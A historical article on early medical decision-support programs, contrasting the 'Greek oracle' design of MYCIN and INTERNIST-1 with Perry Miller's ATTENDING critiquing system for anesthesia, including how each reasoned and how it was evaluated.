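# The Greek oracle model and critiquing systems in medical decision support

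## Computer advice for physicians before 1983

Clinical decision support is the use of computer programs to help physicians diagnose and treat patients. Such programs date from the 1960s, and by the 1980s the people who built them disagreed about how to divide the work between program and physician. In one design, which its critics named the Greek oracle model, the physician enters the case and the program works out an answer. In the other, a critiquing system, the physician first states a diagnosis or a plan, and the program comments on its risks, gaps and alternatives. Perry L. Miller of Yale built ATTENDING, an early critiquing system for anesthesia. Randolph A. Miller of Pittsburgh and his colleague Fred Masarie announced the demise of the oracle model in 1990, referring mostly to programs from the 1970s.

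Physicians diagnose and manage illness. Diagnosis means finding the disease that explains the patient's findings, which are the symptoms, the signs on examination and the laboratory results. Several diseases can usually produce the same findings, so the physician keeps a list of candidates, normally ranked, called the differential diagnosis. Management means deciding which tests to order, which drugs to give and whether to operate, and these intended actions form the management plan. For example, a man with a severe headache and a stiff neck may have meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The differential diagnosis then lists the possible causes, which include common bacteria, viruses, fungi and tuberculosis. To manage the illness, the physician has to choose antibiotics that night, although the laboratory may need days to grow the organism.

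Szolovits and Pauker, in *Categorical and Probabilistic Reasoning in Medicine Revisited*, call a clean split between diagnosis and treatment too simplistic. A patient's response to a drug is evidence about the disease, and some diagnostic tests cause complications. Early programs nonetheless tended to concentrate on one or the other. INTERNIST-1, a Pittsburgh program for internal medicine, stopped at the diagnosis. MYCIN, a Stanford program for infectious disease, went on to recommend treatment, and it could do so without first settling the diagnosis. It proposed drugs against every infection it rated as a strong possibility, because leaving a serious infection untreated is usually far more dangerous than treating it.

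### Rules and the knowledge base

MYCIN is the standard early example of an expert system, a program that gives advice based on a specialist's knowledge written down in explicit form. *Artificial intelligence research in anesthesia and intensive care* (Rennels and Perry Miller, 1988) describes how computer specialists build such a system by working with an expert in the field until the expert's knowledge is concrete enough to put into the machine. The builders store the resulting medical facts and rules, called the knowledge base, separately from the procedure for reasoning with them, so a physician can read and correct the medical content without reading the program.

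MYCIN's medicine took the form of If-Then rules. Each has a test and a conclusion that the program draws when the test comes out true. The rule for recognizing Staphylococcus, a common bacterium, has three conditions. In plain words:

> If the organism is gram-positive (it holds a certain laboratory stain),
> and it is a coccus (round),
> and it grows in clumps,
> then there is suggestive evidence, of strength 0.7, that it is Staphylococcus.

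The 0.7 is a certainty factor. Scott, Clancey and colleagues (1977), in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, define it as how strongly the conclusion should be believed if the conditions are definitely true. When the conditions are uncertain, the program scales the figure down. Szolovits and Pauker call the scheme idiosyncratic and recall that its designers had to revise it when they saw faults in its results.

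William Clancey, who worked on MYCIN's explanations, once labelled a printout of its rules "What Mycin Knows". He later decided that an accurate label would have described the rules as the team's representations of what three named doctors knew.

MYCIN worked backwards through its rules. It started from the goal of choosing a treatment, looked for rules whose conclusions would serve that goal, and made the conditions of those rules its next goals. To identify an organism, it might first need to determine the organism's family, and to determine the family, it might need to establish whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital. No rule could supply that fact, so the program prompted the physician for it.

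### A consultation

The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a 1978 session on a real patient, a 34-year-old man with meningitis whom Stanford physicians had treated without the program's help. The user typed answers to 43 numbered questions at a terminal, most of them in a word or a number. The first questions covered the patient's name, age, sex and race. The user then filled in tables of laboratory cultures and of drugs the patient was already taking, and answered a long series of mostly yes-or-no questions about an abnormal chest X-ray, crowded living conditions, brain surgery, removal of the spleen and burns. The user could answer "unknown" or add a number from 1 to 10 to show how certain an answer was. The spinal fluid culture was still pending and the smear had shown no organism, so the program had to rely on the clinical picture.

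MYCIN fixed the order of its questions. A physician who thought one finding decisive could not volunteer it and had to wait for the relevant question, as the program's developers concede in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*.

The user could, however, ask the program to explain its questions. When the program asked, in question 35, whether the patient had caught the meningitis in hospital, the user typed WHY, and the program printed the rule it was trying to apply. Five of the rule's conditions already held, among them that the infection was bacterial and that the patient was more than ten days old. If the sixth also held, there would be evidence for several organisms, most strongly for *E. coli*, at 0.75. The user then typed HOW and the number of a condition to find out how the program had established that the infection was bacterial, and it listed seven rules with a figure for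 each. When the user typed HOW for the age condition, the program replied that the user had given the age in answer to question 2.

Both commands used a record of the session, which Scott and colleagues call the history tree. It stored every goal the program had pursued and every rule it had tried for each. WHY displayed the rule that linked the current question to the goal above it, and a second WHY went one level higher. When the user asked WHY twice about burns, the program replied first that burns bear on which organisms are likely, and then that the choice of drugs depends on the organisms. HOW went down the tree to the rules or typed answers that had settled a point.

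A physician who asked why MYCIN had concluded that an organism was probably Staphylococcus would have received, in English, the three conditions of the rule it had used. These showed how the program reached its conclusion, but not why one of them, growth in clumps, should point to Staphylococcus. For some rules the user could call up a written justification and a journal reference, but Rennels and Miller report that MYCIN's researchers came to think the existing program could not produce adequate explanations. They argued that a good explanation often needs a more strategic view of the medical task than a program needs to perform well.

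After its questions about the infection, MYCIN listed four organisms that the treatment should cover. It then asked three final questions, on allergy, kidney function and weight, and printed its recommendation of 3.5 grams of ampicillin every four hours and 119 milligrams of gentamicin every eight. Both doses were calculated from a body weight of 70 kilograms, and the program warned against mixing the two drugs in one bottle. The user asked for the next best choice, ruled out ampicillin, and received gentamicin with penicillin. After the consultation, another command prompted the user for an alternative treatment and compared it with the program's. Physicians could therefore enter their own plan, but only after MYCIN had given its recommendation.

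### The evaluation of 1979

An earlier test of MYCIN, on blood infections, was hard to interpret because it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed about the best treatment for each case. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) describes a second test that at least corrected the lack of blinding.

A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods picked ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records, which had to include tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial disease. The team wrote a detailed summary of each case up to the point of treatment and ran MYCIN on the summaries alone. Five members of Stanford's infectious disease faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed from the same summaries. They could consult any textbook and had no time limit. The treatments the patients had actually received served as a tenth set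 of prescriptions.

Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on the management of meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. For each case they wrote down their own recommendation and rated each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and a uniform format, and the judges did not know that a computer program had produced one in every ten. The table counts the first two ratings as acceptable.

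| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most judges (of 10) | Cases where treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
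| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, with 65% against an average of 55.5% for the five faculty members, but it led the best of them by only two ratings out of eighty. The significance test that Yu and colleagues report (p < 0.01) rejects only the hypothesis that all ten prescribers were equally good, and the student's score probably contributed much to that result. It is fair to conclude from these numbers that MYCIN was as good as the specialists, but not that it was better.

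Even specialists at a leading hospital won their peers' approval only a little more than half the time, so there was no agreed right answer for a program to match. In each of the three cases where MYCIN did not win approval from most judges, it had prescribed penicillin alone and at least half of them wanted two drugs. The physicians who had treated the patients never missed a treatable organism either, but they achieved this by giving two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

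Yu and colleagues acknowledge that ten cases is a small number, which they accepted because the judges' time was limited. A more important limit for the later debate is that the study compared MYCIN with physicians. No physician prescribed with MYCIN's advice, so the ratings do not show whether physicians who consult MYCIN treat patients better than those who do not. Yu and colleagues also left open whether practicing physicians would accept the program and how it would affect patients.

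### The statistical alternative

Shortliffe and Clancey, in *Anticipating the Second Decade*, recall that researchers relied on probability and other numerical methods in the 1960s, then turned to symbolic rules in the 1970s partly because they wanted programs that could justify their decisions in terms a physician would understand. One statistical program outlasted this shift. F. T. de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues first reported it in 1972. It dealt with acute abdominal pain, where the physician must quickly tell appendicitis and other emergencies from pain that will pass.

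De Dombal's program used Bayes's theorem, the rule in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence. For two diseases A and B and a finding F, the theorem gives:

P(A | F) / P(B | F) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(F | A) / P(F | B)]

The odds of A over B after a finding equal the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the finding's frequency in A to its frequency in B. For example, if A and B are equally common, and the finding occurs in 80% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B, the odds on A become 4 to 1. A second finding, present in 60% of patients with A and 30% of patients with B, doubles the odds to 8 to 1. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, among patients with the same disease, one finding does not make the other more likely. Szolovits and Pauker call this blanket assumption clearly wrong for medicine, but doing without it would have required vast numbers of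 joint probabilities for even a small diagnostic problem.

The percentages can come from counting patients or from asking doctors to estimate them. In *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain using "Estimates" Provided by Clinicians*, Leaper, Horrocks and colleagues (1972) ran the program on 472 patients with data from 600 earlier cases, and again with estimates from six clinicians.

A later test raised the possibility that the program's main effect was on the doctors. Wilson, Horrocks and colleagues (1975), in *Simplified computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, gave a simpler version to staff who had never used the system. After two months of learning, the program diagnosed more accurately than the unaided clinicians. But the clinicians' unaided accuracy rose from 73% to 84% over the first five months, and fell back after the researchers withdrew the computer's feedback.

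### High marks and few users

De Dombal's program did reach the wards, at least in trials. *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (Adams, Chan and colleagues, 1986) reports on 16,737 patients in eight British centres, before and after the program was introduced. The first doctor's diagnosis was right in 45.6% of cases before and 65.3% after. Part of this improvement came from the program's structured form for recording findings. Where doctors had only the form, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%; with the computer as well, it reached 64.8%. Staff obtained the computer's feedback in about three quarters of eligible cases. Doctors operated the computer themselves in 44.5% of eligible cases, and research assistants accounted for most of the remaining use.

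Shortliffe and Clancey write that the medical profession had heard computing praised for more than ten years and "has yet to see a widely accepted decision support system". They list seven things that the builders of such a program should demonstrate: that physicians need it, that it performs like an expert, that physicians can use it, that they choose to keep using it, that it changes what they do, that patients benefit, and that it is worth the cost. They found that most programs had been tested only for expert performance, and that remarkably few had been shown to meet a need. In 1988 Rennels and Miller still described medical artificial intelligence as stuck at the research prototype stage, although industry had adopted methods that medicine had done much to develop. They thought this ironic but understandable, since engineers know what each part of a manufactured device is for, while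 physicians seldom fully understand the mechanism of a disease.

MYCIN never entered routine care. Its developers blamed mostly practical obstacles. By late 1978 they had stopped active work on it and were keeping it running for demonstrations and student projects. The evaluation in which it outscored nine human prescribers was published in 1979. The critics of the 1980s set out to explain why physicians had so little use for a program that prescribed as well as specialists.

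## What the Greek oracle model is, shown on INTERNIST-1

Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie (1990), in *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, partly blamed the ambitious role that early developers had given the computer. They used INTERNIST-1 as their example. The term "Greek oracle" recalls shrines such as Delphi, where visitors asked a priestess a question and took away her answer.

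Shortliffe restated the model in *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine* in 1991. The physician asks the program for advice and answers its questions about the patient, while "otherwise deferring to the dialog style and recommendations of the machine". Shortliffe accepted the criticism of this model, which also applied to MYCIN, a program he had developed.

The model has four features, and a program can have some of them without the others:

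1. The physician supplies all the findings, and the program has no other source of information about the patient.
2. The program controls the questioning.
3. The program does all the reasoning that leads from the findings to the answer.
4. The physician's own hypothesis is never an input.

Shortliffe's summary covers the first three fairly directly. The fourth is implicit, because a physician who only answers questions gets no chance to say which disease he suspects.

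A program can have all four features even if its developers never meant to replace physicians. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) describes the program as one of many tools for extending what a physician can do. But its developers did want it to direct the session. *Two and one-half Millennia And Four Decades of Clinical Decision Support* (Randolph Miller, 2002) lists among the project's goals building a program that could lead the physician through the work-up, the series of questions, examinations and tests that ends in a diagnosis.

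### The disease profiles

INTERNIST-1 began as an attempt to capture the reasoning of Jack Myers, who had chaired the department of medicine at Pittsburgh until 1970. Other leading clinicians brought Myers their hardest cases, and Harry Pople, a computer scientist, analyzed his reasoning as he thought aloud about them. Randolph Miller (2010), in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference (QMR) Computer-Assisted Diagnosis*, recalls joining them in 1973 as a second-year medical student, just as they were giving up on their first program. That program reasoned from the causal mechanisms of disease, and its running time grew exponentially with the number of findings. Myers suggested a more empirical approach.

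The new knowledge base consisted mainly of disease profiles. A profile lists the findings that physicians have reported in patients with one disease, including age, sex and predisposing factors. Myers admitted a finding only if two separate groups had reported it from patients they had seen themselves. A student or physician who wrote a profile typically read 50 to 250 journal articles and worked full-time for two to four weeks. By 1982 the team had put in 15 person-years and had over 500 profiles, which used about 3,550 possible findings. About 2,600 links connected diseases that cause, precede or accompany one another.

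Each finding in a profile has two numbers. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, indicates how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, indicates how often patients with the disease have the finding. In the profile of alcoholic hepatitis, an inflammation of the liver caused by drinking, fever has an evoking strength of 0 and a frequency of 4. Most of these patients have a fever, but so many other illnesses cause fever that it does not suggest this one. Mallory bodies, clumps of protein that a pathologist sees in liver cells, score 3 on both scales. About half the patients have them, and alcoholic hepatitis is their most common cause.

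A third number, the import, rates from 1 to 5 how important it is to explain a finding in any patient, and is the same for every disease. Miller and colleagues stress that all three numbers are shorthand for judgments, because the medical literature mostly lacks true quantitative data. The program converts the numbers to points on a steeply rising scale.

| Value | Evoking strength | Points if present | Frequency | Points if absent | Import | Points if unexplained |
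|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Too common to suggest any disease | +1 | – | – | – | – |
| 1 | Disease is a rare cause of the finding | +4 | Rare in the disease | −1 | Usually unimportant | −2 |
| 2 | Causes a substantial minority of instances | +10 | Substantial minority of cases | −4 | Often possible to ignore | −6 |
| 3 | Most common cause, but not overwhelmingly so | +20 | About half of cases | −7 | Medium importance | −10 |
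| 4 | Overwhelming cause | +40 | Substantial majority of cases | −15 | Rarely possible to disregard | −20 |
| 5 | Finding proves the disease | +80 | Essentially all cases | −30 | Some diagnosis must explain it | −40 |

### A worked score

The physician first enters which findings are present and which are absent. The program retrieves every disease whose profile contains at least one of the present findings and combines these diseases into a master list. For each disease, it then sorts the findings into four groups: those the disease explains, those expected with the disease but absent in the patient, those the disease leaves unexplained, and those not yet checked. The program uses the first three groups to score the disease and the fourth to choose questions.

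An invented patient, a man of 40 who has been drinking, has jaundice, fever, tenderness over the liver and a moderately raised blood level of SGOT, a liver enzyme. He has not been vomiting. The physician also hears a friction rub, a grating sound from inflamed membranes around the lungs. The rub is not in the profile of alcoholic hepatitis. The 1982 paper gives no imports for individual findings, so this example assumes an import of 3 for the rub.

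| Finding | Value used | Points for alcoholic hepatitis |
|---|---|---|
| Age 26 to 55 | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Male | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Recent alcohol intake | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Jaundice | Evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Fever | Evoking strength 0 | +1 |
| Tenderness over the liver | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| SGOT between 120 and 400 | Evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| No recent vomiting | Frequency 4 | −15 |
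| Friction rub | Import 3 (assumed) | −10 |
| Total | | 12 |

A score of 12 means nothing by itself. What counts is the distance to the diseases that compete for the same findings, and the program has to work out which those are. A patient can have two diseases at once, so a high score for a lung disease is no argument against a liver disease. Miller and colleagues solved this with a rule about leftovers. If U(A) is the set of findings that disease A leaves unexplained, and U(B) the set that disease B leaves unexplained, then A and B compete when one set contains the other:

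U(A) ⊆ U(B) or U(B) ⊆ U(A)

In that case the two diseases together explain no more than one of them does alone. Another liver disease that also fails to account for the rub would compete with alcoholic hepatitis. A lung disease that explains the rub but not the jaundice would not compete with it, and the patient might have both.

The program concludes the leading diagnosis if it has no competitor, or if it is at least 90 points ahead of the nearest one. The team chose 90 because it is slightly more than the 80 points for a finding that proves a disease. If the lead is smaller, the program asks questions, and its choice of questions depends on the state of the race:

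- When the runner-up is 46 to 89 points behind, it looks for findings highly specific to the leader, to confirm it.
- When five or more diseases are within 45 points of the leader, it asks about findings that are usual in them, in the hope that negative answers will eliminate some.
- When only two to four are that close, it asks whatever should spread their scores furthest apart.

Suppose the other liver disease has a score of −10. It is 22 points behind alcoholic hepatitis, so the program asks questions that separate the two. It asks all the helpful questions about history and physical examination first, then moves to laboratory tests, and leaves expensive or dangerous tests for last. Suppose a liver biopsy then shows Mallory bodies and a certain pattern of white blood cells, each with an evoking strength of 3. Alcoholic hepatitis gains 40 points and rises to 52. If the competitor explains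 neither finding and each has an import of 4, it loses 40 points and falls to −50. The lead is now 102 points, and the program concludes alcoholic hepatitis. If the biopsy had not shown the white cell pattern, alcoholic hepatitis would have lost 30 points, because the pattern's frequency in the disease is 5.

The program then sets aside every finding that the diagnosis explains and starts again with the rest. Diseases linked to the one it has just diagnosed get a bonus of 20 points times the frequency recorded for the link. For example, hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver failure, would start the next round with 40 extra points. The program stops when no remaining finding has an import above 2. It cannot take back a diagnosis, even if later answers contradict it.

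### The physician's part in a session

Miller and colleagues print a session on a woman over 55 with jaundice, an enlarged liver and fluid in the abdomen. The user entered 50 findings as present and 15 as absent, all in the program's own vocabulary. This gave the user more freedom than MYCIN did. Once the user typed GO, the program took control of the session.

INTERNIST-1 narrowed the liver problem to two diseases, chronic active hepatitis and primary biliary cirrhosis. It then asked about cholesterol in the blood, fatty deposits in the skin and abnormally shaped red cells. It also asked about kidney function, because kidney failure makes the urine test it was going to ask about next unreliable. After several answers of "no" or "not available", it concluded that the patient had chronic active hepatitis. It then explained the abdominal fluid and the signs related to confusion as consequences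 of the liver disease. For the signs related to confusion, it asked for a spinal fluid result, but nobody had tested the fluid. With no useful question left, it relaxed its threshold and concluded that the patient had hepatic encephalopathy.

Miller and colleagues explained the reason for the kidney questions in a comment added for their readers. The user at the terminal saw the questions, the names of the leading diseases, and two lists of findings, those that the leading diagnosis explained and those that it did not. The physician never names a suspected disease during the session. Physicians could enter old illnesses as history (this patient had once had a peptic ulcer), but one who suspected biliary cirrhosis from the start could not enter that suspicion and get a response to it.

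### The 1982 test

The team tested INTERNIST-1 on clinicopathological cases, which are difficult published cases with a diagnosis confirmed by a pathologist. The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes them from the Massachusetts General Hospital. An invited expert, the discussant, reasons through the case in front of colleagues before the pathologist gives the diagnosis. The team used cases from 1969, a year from which no case had previously been entered into the program. They entered only the information the discussant had, and did not change the knowledge base during the test.

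They reviewed 42 cases and kept the 19 whose major diagnoses, 43 in total, were all in the knowledge base. They counted a diagnosis as correct if the program or physician gave it outright or put it at the top of an unresolved list.

| Result | INTERNIST-1 | Hospital clinicians | Discussants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, stated outright | 17 | 23 | 29 |
| Correct, top of an unresolved list | 8 | 5 | 6 |
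| Total correct, of 43 | 25 (58%) | 28 (65%) | 35 (81%) |
| Missed | 18 | 15 | 8 |
| Wrong diagnoses made | 11 | 13 | 13 |

INTERNIST-1 made clearly fewer correct diagnoses than the discussants. It made only three fewer than the clinicians who had treated the patients, and with 43 diagnoses in total, that gap is too small to rank one above the other. It was also no more likely than either group to name diseases the patients did not have. It missed 18 diagnoses, and the clinicians, the discussant or both also missed 11 of these. This is an impressive result across the whole of internal medicine for a program that adds up rough judgments.

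However, the selection of cases makes the program look better than it would in practice. The team estimated that the knowledge base covered 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. A case with three such diagnoses would then have at best a 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%, chance of being fully covered, which is close to the 19 of 42 cases that were. Miller and colleagues left out the other 23, in which the program was bound to miss at least one major diagnosis, because they considered them an unfair test of the system. Van Ginneken (1999), in *Diagnostic Support*, replies that a test must also be fair to the user, who cannot select patients this way in advance. A smaller concern is that project members read the final diagnoses before anyone entered a case, which may have influenced how they translated the findings into the program's vocabulary.

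Miller and colleagues wrote that INTERNIST-1 was not reliable enough for clinical use, and that clinicopathological cases should not be used to validate a program for that purpose.

### What the program could not represent

Their paper openly describes the faults that made the program fail. Three of these faults concern information that the physician usually has but INTERNIST-1 could not use.

The program did not represent time and put all findings into a single list, regardless of when they had appeared. Randolph Miller gives the example of appendicitis, in which pain begins around the navel, moves to the lower right within hours, and is followed by fever. A patient with Crohn's disease, a chronic inflammation of the bowel, may have had the lower right pain and fever for a long time before pain appears around the navel. The two patients' lists would differ only in that one would contain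 acute abdominal pain and the other chronic abdominal pain.

INTERNIST-1 also could not reason about anatomy. In one test case, it could not tell whether pressure on the patient's stomach came from a mass in the pancreas or in the liver, and it diagnosed liver cancer when the patient had pancreatitis.

The third gap was in recognizing severity, and it caused two of the program's failures in the test. The program did not recognize how severe a case of low blood potassium was, or how extensively an organ was affected by inflammation of the blood vessels.

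The most frequent fault, with six instances, was that the program attributed findings to the wrong cause. Once it had concluded that a patient had a disease, it attributed every finding on that disease's profile to the disease, but the profiles included causes of the disease as well as its effects. In one case it treated low potassium as a result of hepatic encephalopathy. Low potassium can help to bring on encephalopathy, so the program should have looked for a separate cause of the low potassium.

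INTERNIST-1 also counted related findings twice. When one form of bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, builds up in the blood, it usually also appears in the urine. The alcoholic hepatitis profile gives each of these findings an evoking strength of 2, so a single disturbance adds 20 points to the diagnosis's score instead of 10. Miller and colleagues found that this biased the program towards the most common explanation for a set of findings.

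Pople started work on a successor, CADUCEUS, that would represent time, place and severity. Myers calculated that he had already spent a person-decade on the existing profiles and said he did not have another person-century left for the new ones. So the limits stayed, and the oracle design made them worse. A physician who knows that the patient's pain moved can use that fact if he does the reasoning himself, even though the program has no term for it. When the program does all the reasoning, anything it has no term for cannot affect the diagnosis.

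### Three hard cases

INTERNIST-1 has all four features, except that the physician has freedom in the opening list. Other programs fit the model less closely and help show which features matter most.

| Program | Physician supplies all findings | Program controls questioning | Program does all the reasoning | Physician's hypothesis is never an input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERNIST-1 | Yes | Yes, after the opening list | Yes | Yes |
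| MYCIN, which explains itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until it has given its advice |
| A program that returns a ranked list | Yes | Varies | All but the final choice | Yes |
| Automatic electrocardiogram reading | No | No questions | Yes, for the tracing | Yes |

MYCIN could justify its questions and conclusions, as its 1978 session showed. Such reasons help physicians, though a program that gives them may still be an oracle. Van Ginneken writes that physicians do not want a "black box" that produces a diagnosis without explanation, because it disregards their expertise and may leave them feeling de-skilled. A physician who reads the rule behind a conclusion can notice that one of its conditions is false for the patient and reject the advice on that basis.

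Explanation removes the secrecy of the oracle, but it does not change the division of work between the program and the physician. Information still passes only from the program to the physician, and it covers only how the program reached its own answer. A physician who suspects tuberculosis and reads a sound argument for a bacterial infection still does not learn which findings the program would count as fitting tuberculosis, which are missing, or what test would distinguish the two diagnoses. He has to make that comparison himself. MYCIN's comparison of treatments did part of this for him, but only after the program had given its answer.

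A program that returns a ranked list is a milder form of oracle, because the physician can choose among the program's hypotheses but cannot add his own. INTERNIST-1 returned such a list when it ran out of useful questions and several candidate diagnoses remained. In the 1982 test, a correct diagnosis in second place counted as a miss, although a physician reading the list might well have recognized it. If the physician's own candidate is not on the list, he cannot immediately tell whether the program rejected it or did not have it in its knowledge base, as van Ginneken points out. INTERNIST-1's users would have faced this problem often, because at least a quarter of major diagnoses were outside its knowledge base.

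The remedy could use the medical knowledge INTERNIST-1 already had. For each disease under consideration, the program already recorded which findings the disease explained and which expected findings were missing. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference, let the physician name a diagnosis and see much the same lists.

The automatic electrocardiogram reading is the hardest example to classify. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, and many machines print an interpretation above the tracing. The first two features are missing because the physician types in no findings and answers no questions. The last two are present because the program interprets the tracing alone, without knowing what the physician suspects. But the program is an oracle only for the tracing. The physician has not handed over the patient's case, and he still has to combine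 the printout with everything else he knows about the patient.

Physicians accepted this kind of program. Randolph Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, noted that diagnostic programs, "many simple and some complex", had become ubiquitous, even though no single one was in widespread use. In his 2002 lecture he said that the ones that had spread were small, focused programs that interpret electrocardiograms, blood gases and lung function tests. All of them can reason without the physician's hypothesis, so that feature alone cannot explain why INTERNIST-1 stayed in the laboratory. Having a narrow task and no long question session must also have helped these programs spread.

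## What critiquing is, shown on ATTENDING

Perry Miller's program ATTENDING started from the anesthetist's plan. An anesthetist preparing for an operation usually has a plan already, and a colleague might reasonably have chosen another. An electrocardiogram program, by contrast, can do its job without knowing what the physician suspects.

A critiquing system takes a description of the patient and the physician's own plan or diagnosis. It returns a discussion of the proposal, and the physician then makes the choice. Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, similarly writes that the usual expert system takes a problem and returns a solution, while a critic also takes a proposed solution and returns comments meant to improve it. Rennels and Miller count critics as expert systems too, since they also depend on a specialist's knowledge.

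Gertner opens with an example of a human critic. A resident, a physician still in specialist training, is treating a patient who has been shot in the abdomen and is losing blood fast. He plans a CT scan to find the bleeding and then surgery. The senior surgeon tells him that an ordinary X-ray would give the same information sooner, and that he should also X-ray the chest in case the bullet travelled upward. If the surgeon had recited his own whole plan instead, the resident would have had to spot these two differences himself. American hospitals call the senior physician who supervises residents the attending, which presumably explains the program's name.

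Rennels and Miller describe critiquing as a different form of computer explanation. A critic organizes its explanation around the physician's idea from the start, whereas MYCIN explained its own chain of rules.

### An advice program for anesthetists

Anesthesia already had a program of the usual kind, which Harrison and Johnson published in 1980 and Rennels and Miller describe alongside ATTENDING. Most of its roughly one thousand If-Then rules linked one fact about the patient directly to one recommendation. The recommendation could be to use something, to avoid something (such as vasopressors, which raise blood pressure), or to consider something especially important (such as a line into a vein).

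Because each fact triggered its own recommendations, the advice for one of the patient's problems could contradict the advice for another. The design allowed extra rules to replace two conflicting recommendations with a third, but the builders didn't write most of these rules. The anesthetist received a list of reminders and had to reconcile them.

In a later version by Dodson, Harrison and Rector, the user could ask why the program had suggested a type of drug, or why it had not. Asking "why not" comes close to critiquing, because the user can ask about a drug he has in mind. But he has to know which drug to ask about, and the program never receives his whole plan. If he has overlooked a danger in one part of the plan, he has no reason to ask about that part.

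### The plan as a path through a network

Perry Miller, then an assistant professor of anesthesiology at Yale, described ATTENDING in two 1983 papers. *Critiquing Anesthetic Management* presented the system to anesthetists. *ATTENDING*, written for computer scientists, set out the technical problems of building a critic. The program must be able to consider every possible approach to the patient, weigh the risks and benefits of each, and turn a complicated analysis into readable prose.

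A session begins with menus. The anesthetist selects the details of the patient and the operation, and then enters his plan in four parts:

- premedication, the drugs given before the anesthetic, for example to calm the patient
- induction, which makes the patient unconscious
- intubation, which places a breathing tube in the windpipe
- maintenance, which keeps the patient anesthetized during the operation

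ATTENDING stores the possible plans as an augmented transition network, a technique W. A. Woods published in 1970 for analyzing English sentences. The network consists of states and arcs that lead from one state to the next. Each arc represents an action, such as giving a particular drug, and some arcs stand for smaller networks with choices of their own. The arc for general anesthesia leads into a network that includes induction, intubation and maintenance, and the arc for intubation leads into a network with several ways of placing the tube. When the program reaches the end of a smaller network, it continues in the larger one. A path through these networks is a complete anesthetic plan.

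Rennels and Miller print part of the network with one anesthetist's plan marked on it. The table lists the main choices.

| Decision | Alternatives in the network | This anesthetist's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing tube | Tube, no tube | Tube |
| How to place it | With the patient awake, rapid sequence, mask with pressure on the throat, normal technique | Rapid sequence, with the muscle relaxant succinylcholine |
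| Induction | Thiopental, ketamine, an inhaled anesthetic | Thiopental |
| Muscle relaxant for maintenance | Curare, pancuronium | Curare |
| Inhaled anesthetic for maintenance | Enflurane, halothane | Enflurane |

If every choice in the table could be combined with every other, the table alone would give 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 48 plans that use a breathing tube. The full network also includes regional anesthesia, which numbs only part of the body, and the choice of premedication. The builders described each technique once in the network, and the program put together whichever combination the anesthetist had entered. This saved the builders from writing out each plan and its criticism separately.

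The menus also limit the anesthetist to techniques that the builders put into the network, so a new drug or an unusual method gets no critique until someone adds an arc for it. INTERNIST-1 had a similar limit with diseases outside its knowledge base, but an anesthetist using ATTENDING would at least notice the gap immediately, because the technique would be missing from the menu.

### Weighing the risks and writing the critique

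Each arc has a list of the risks that its technique may pose in different kinds of patients. ATTENDING examines the arcs on the anesthetist's path and roughly assesses the risks that apply to this patient. It can then refine the assessment with what Perry Miller calls contextual preference rules, which adjust the preference for one technique over another according to the case. For example, a rule could favor one of two drugs with similar risks when the patient has a particular combination of illnesses.

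Miller calls the method heuristic, meaning that it relies on rules of thumb. A full calculation would have required the probability of every complication for every technique in every kind of patient, and the severity of each complication. De Dombal's group could count findings in hundreds of patients with abdominal pain, but it needed figures for only a handful of diseases. The many combinations of technique and illness in ATTENDING's network would have required far more data. Because the method is rough, the anesthetist cannot tell from the critique how large a risk is.

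The program also analyzes other paths through the network that might carry less risk. It passes only those it rates as worth discussing, along with the anesthetist's own plan, to the part of the program that writes the text.

ATTENDING produced its text with PROSENET, Perry Miller's method for keeping the organization of an analysis separate from its English wording. The program first selected the points to make and their order, then assembled sentences from stored words and fragments that fit the patient and the plan. The builders could therefore improve an awkward phrase without touching the medical analysis, or add a risk without rewriting whole paragraphs. A critiquing program needs more flexible text than a program like MYCIN, which could translate one rule at a time, because each critique has to combine the patient's illnesses, the proposed technique and the alternatives, and the same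 combination might never come up twice.

### Thiopental or ketamine

In Rennels and Miller's example of a critique, a man with a history of severe asthma needs an operation. He may also have hypovolemia, too little blood in his circulation. The anesthetist proposes to induce anesthesia with thiopental, a barbiturate injected into a vein.

Two of thiopental's risks apply to this patient. Because he has asthma, the drug might cause bronchospasm, a tightening of the airways. Because he may be short of blood, it might also cause hypotension, a dangerous fall in blood pressure. The obvious place to look for a safer path is the same point in the network, where the anesthetist could choose another induction drug, such as ketamine, without changing the rest of his plan.

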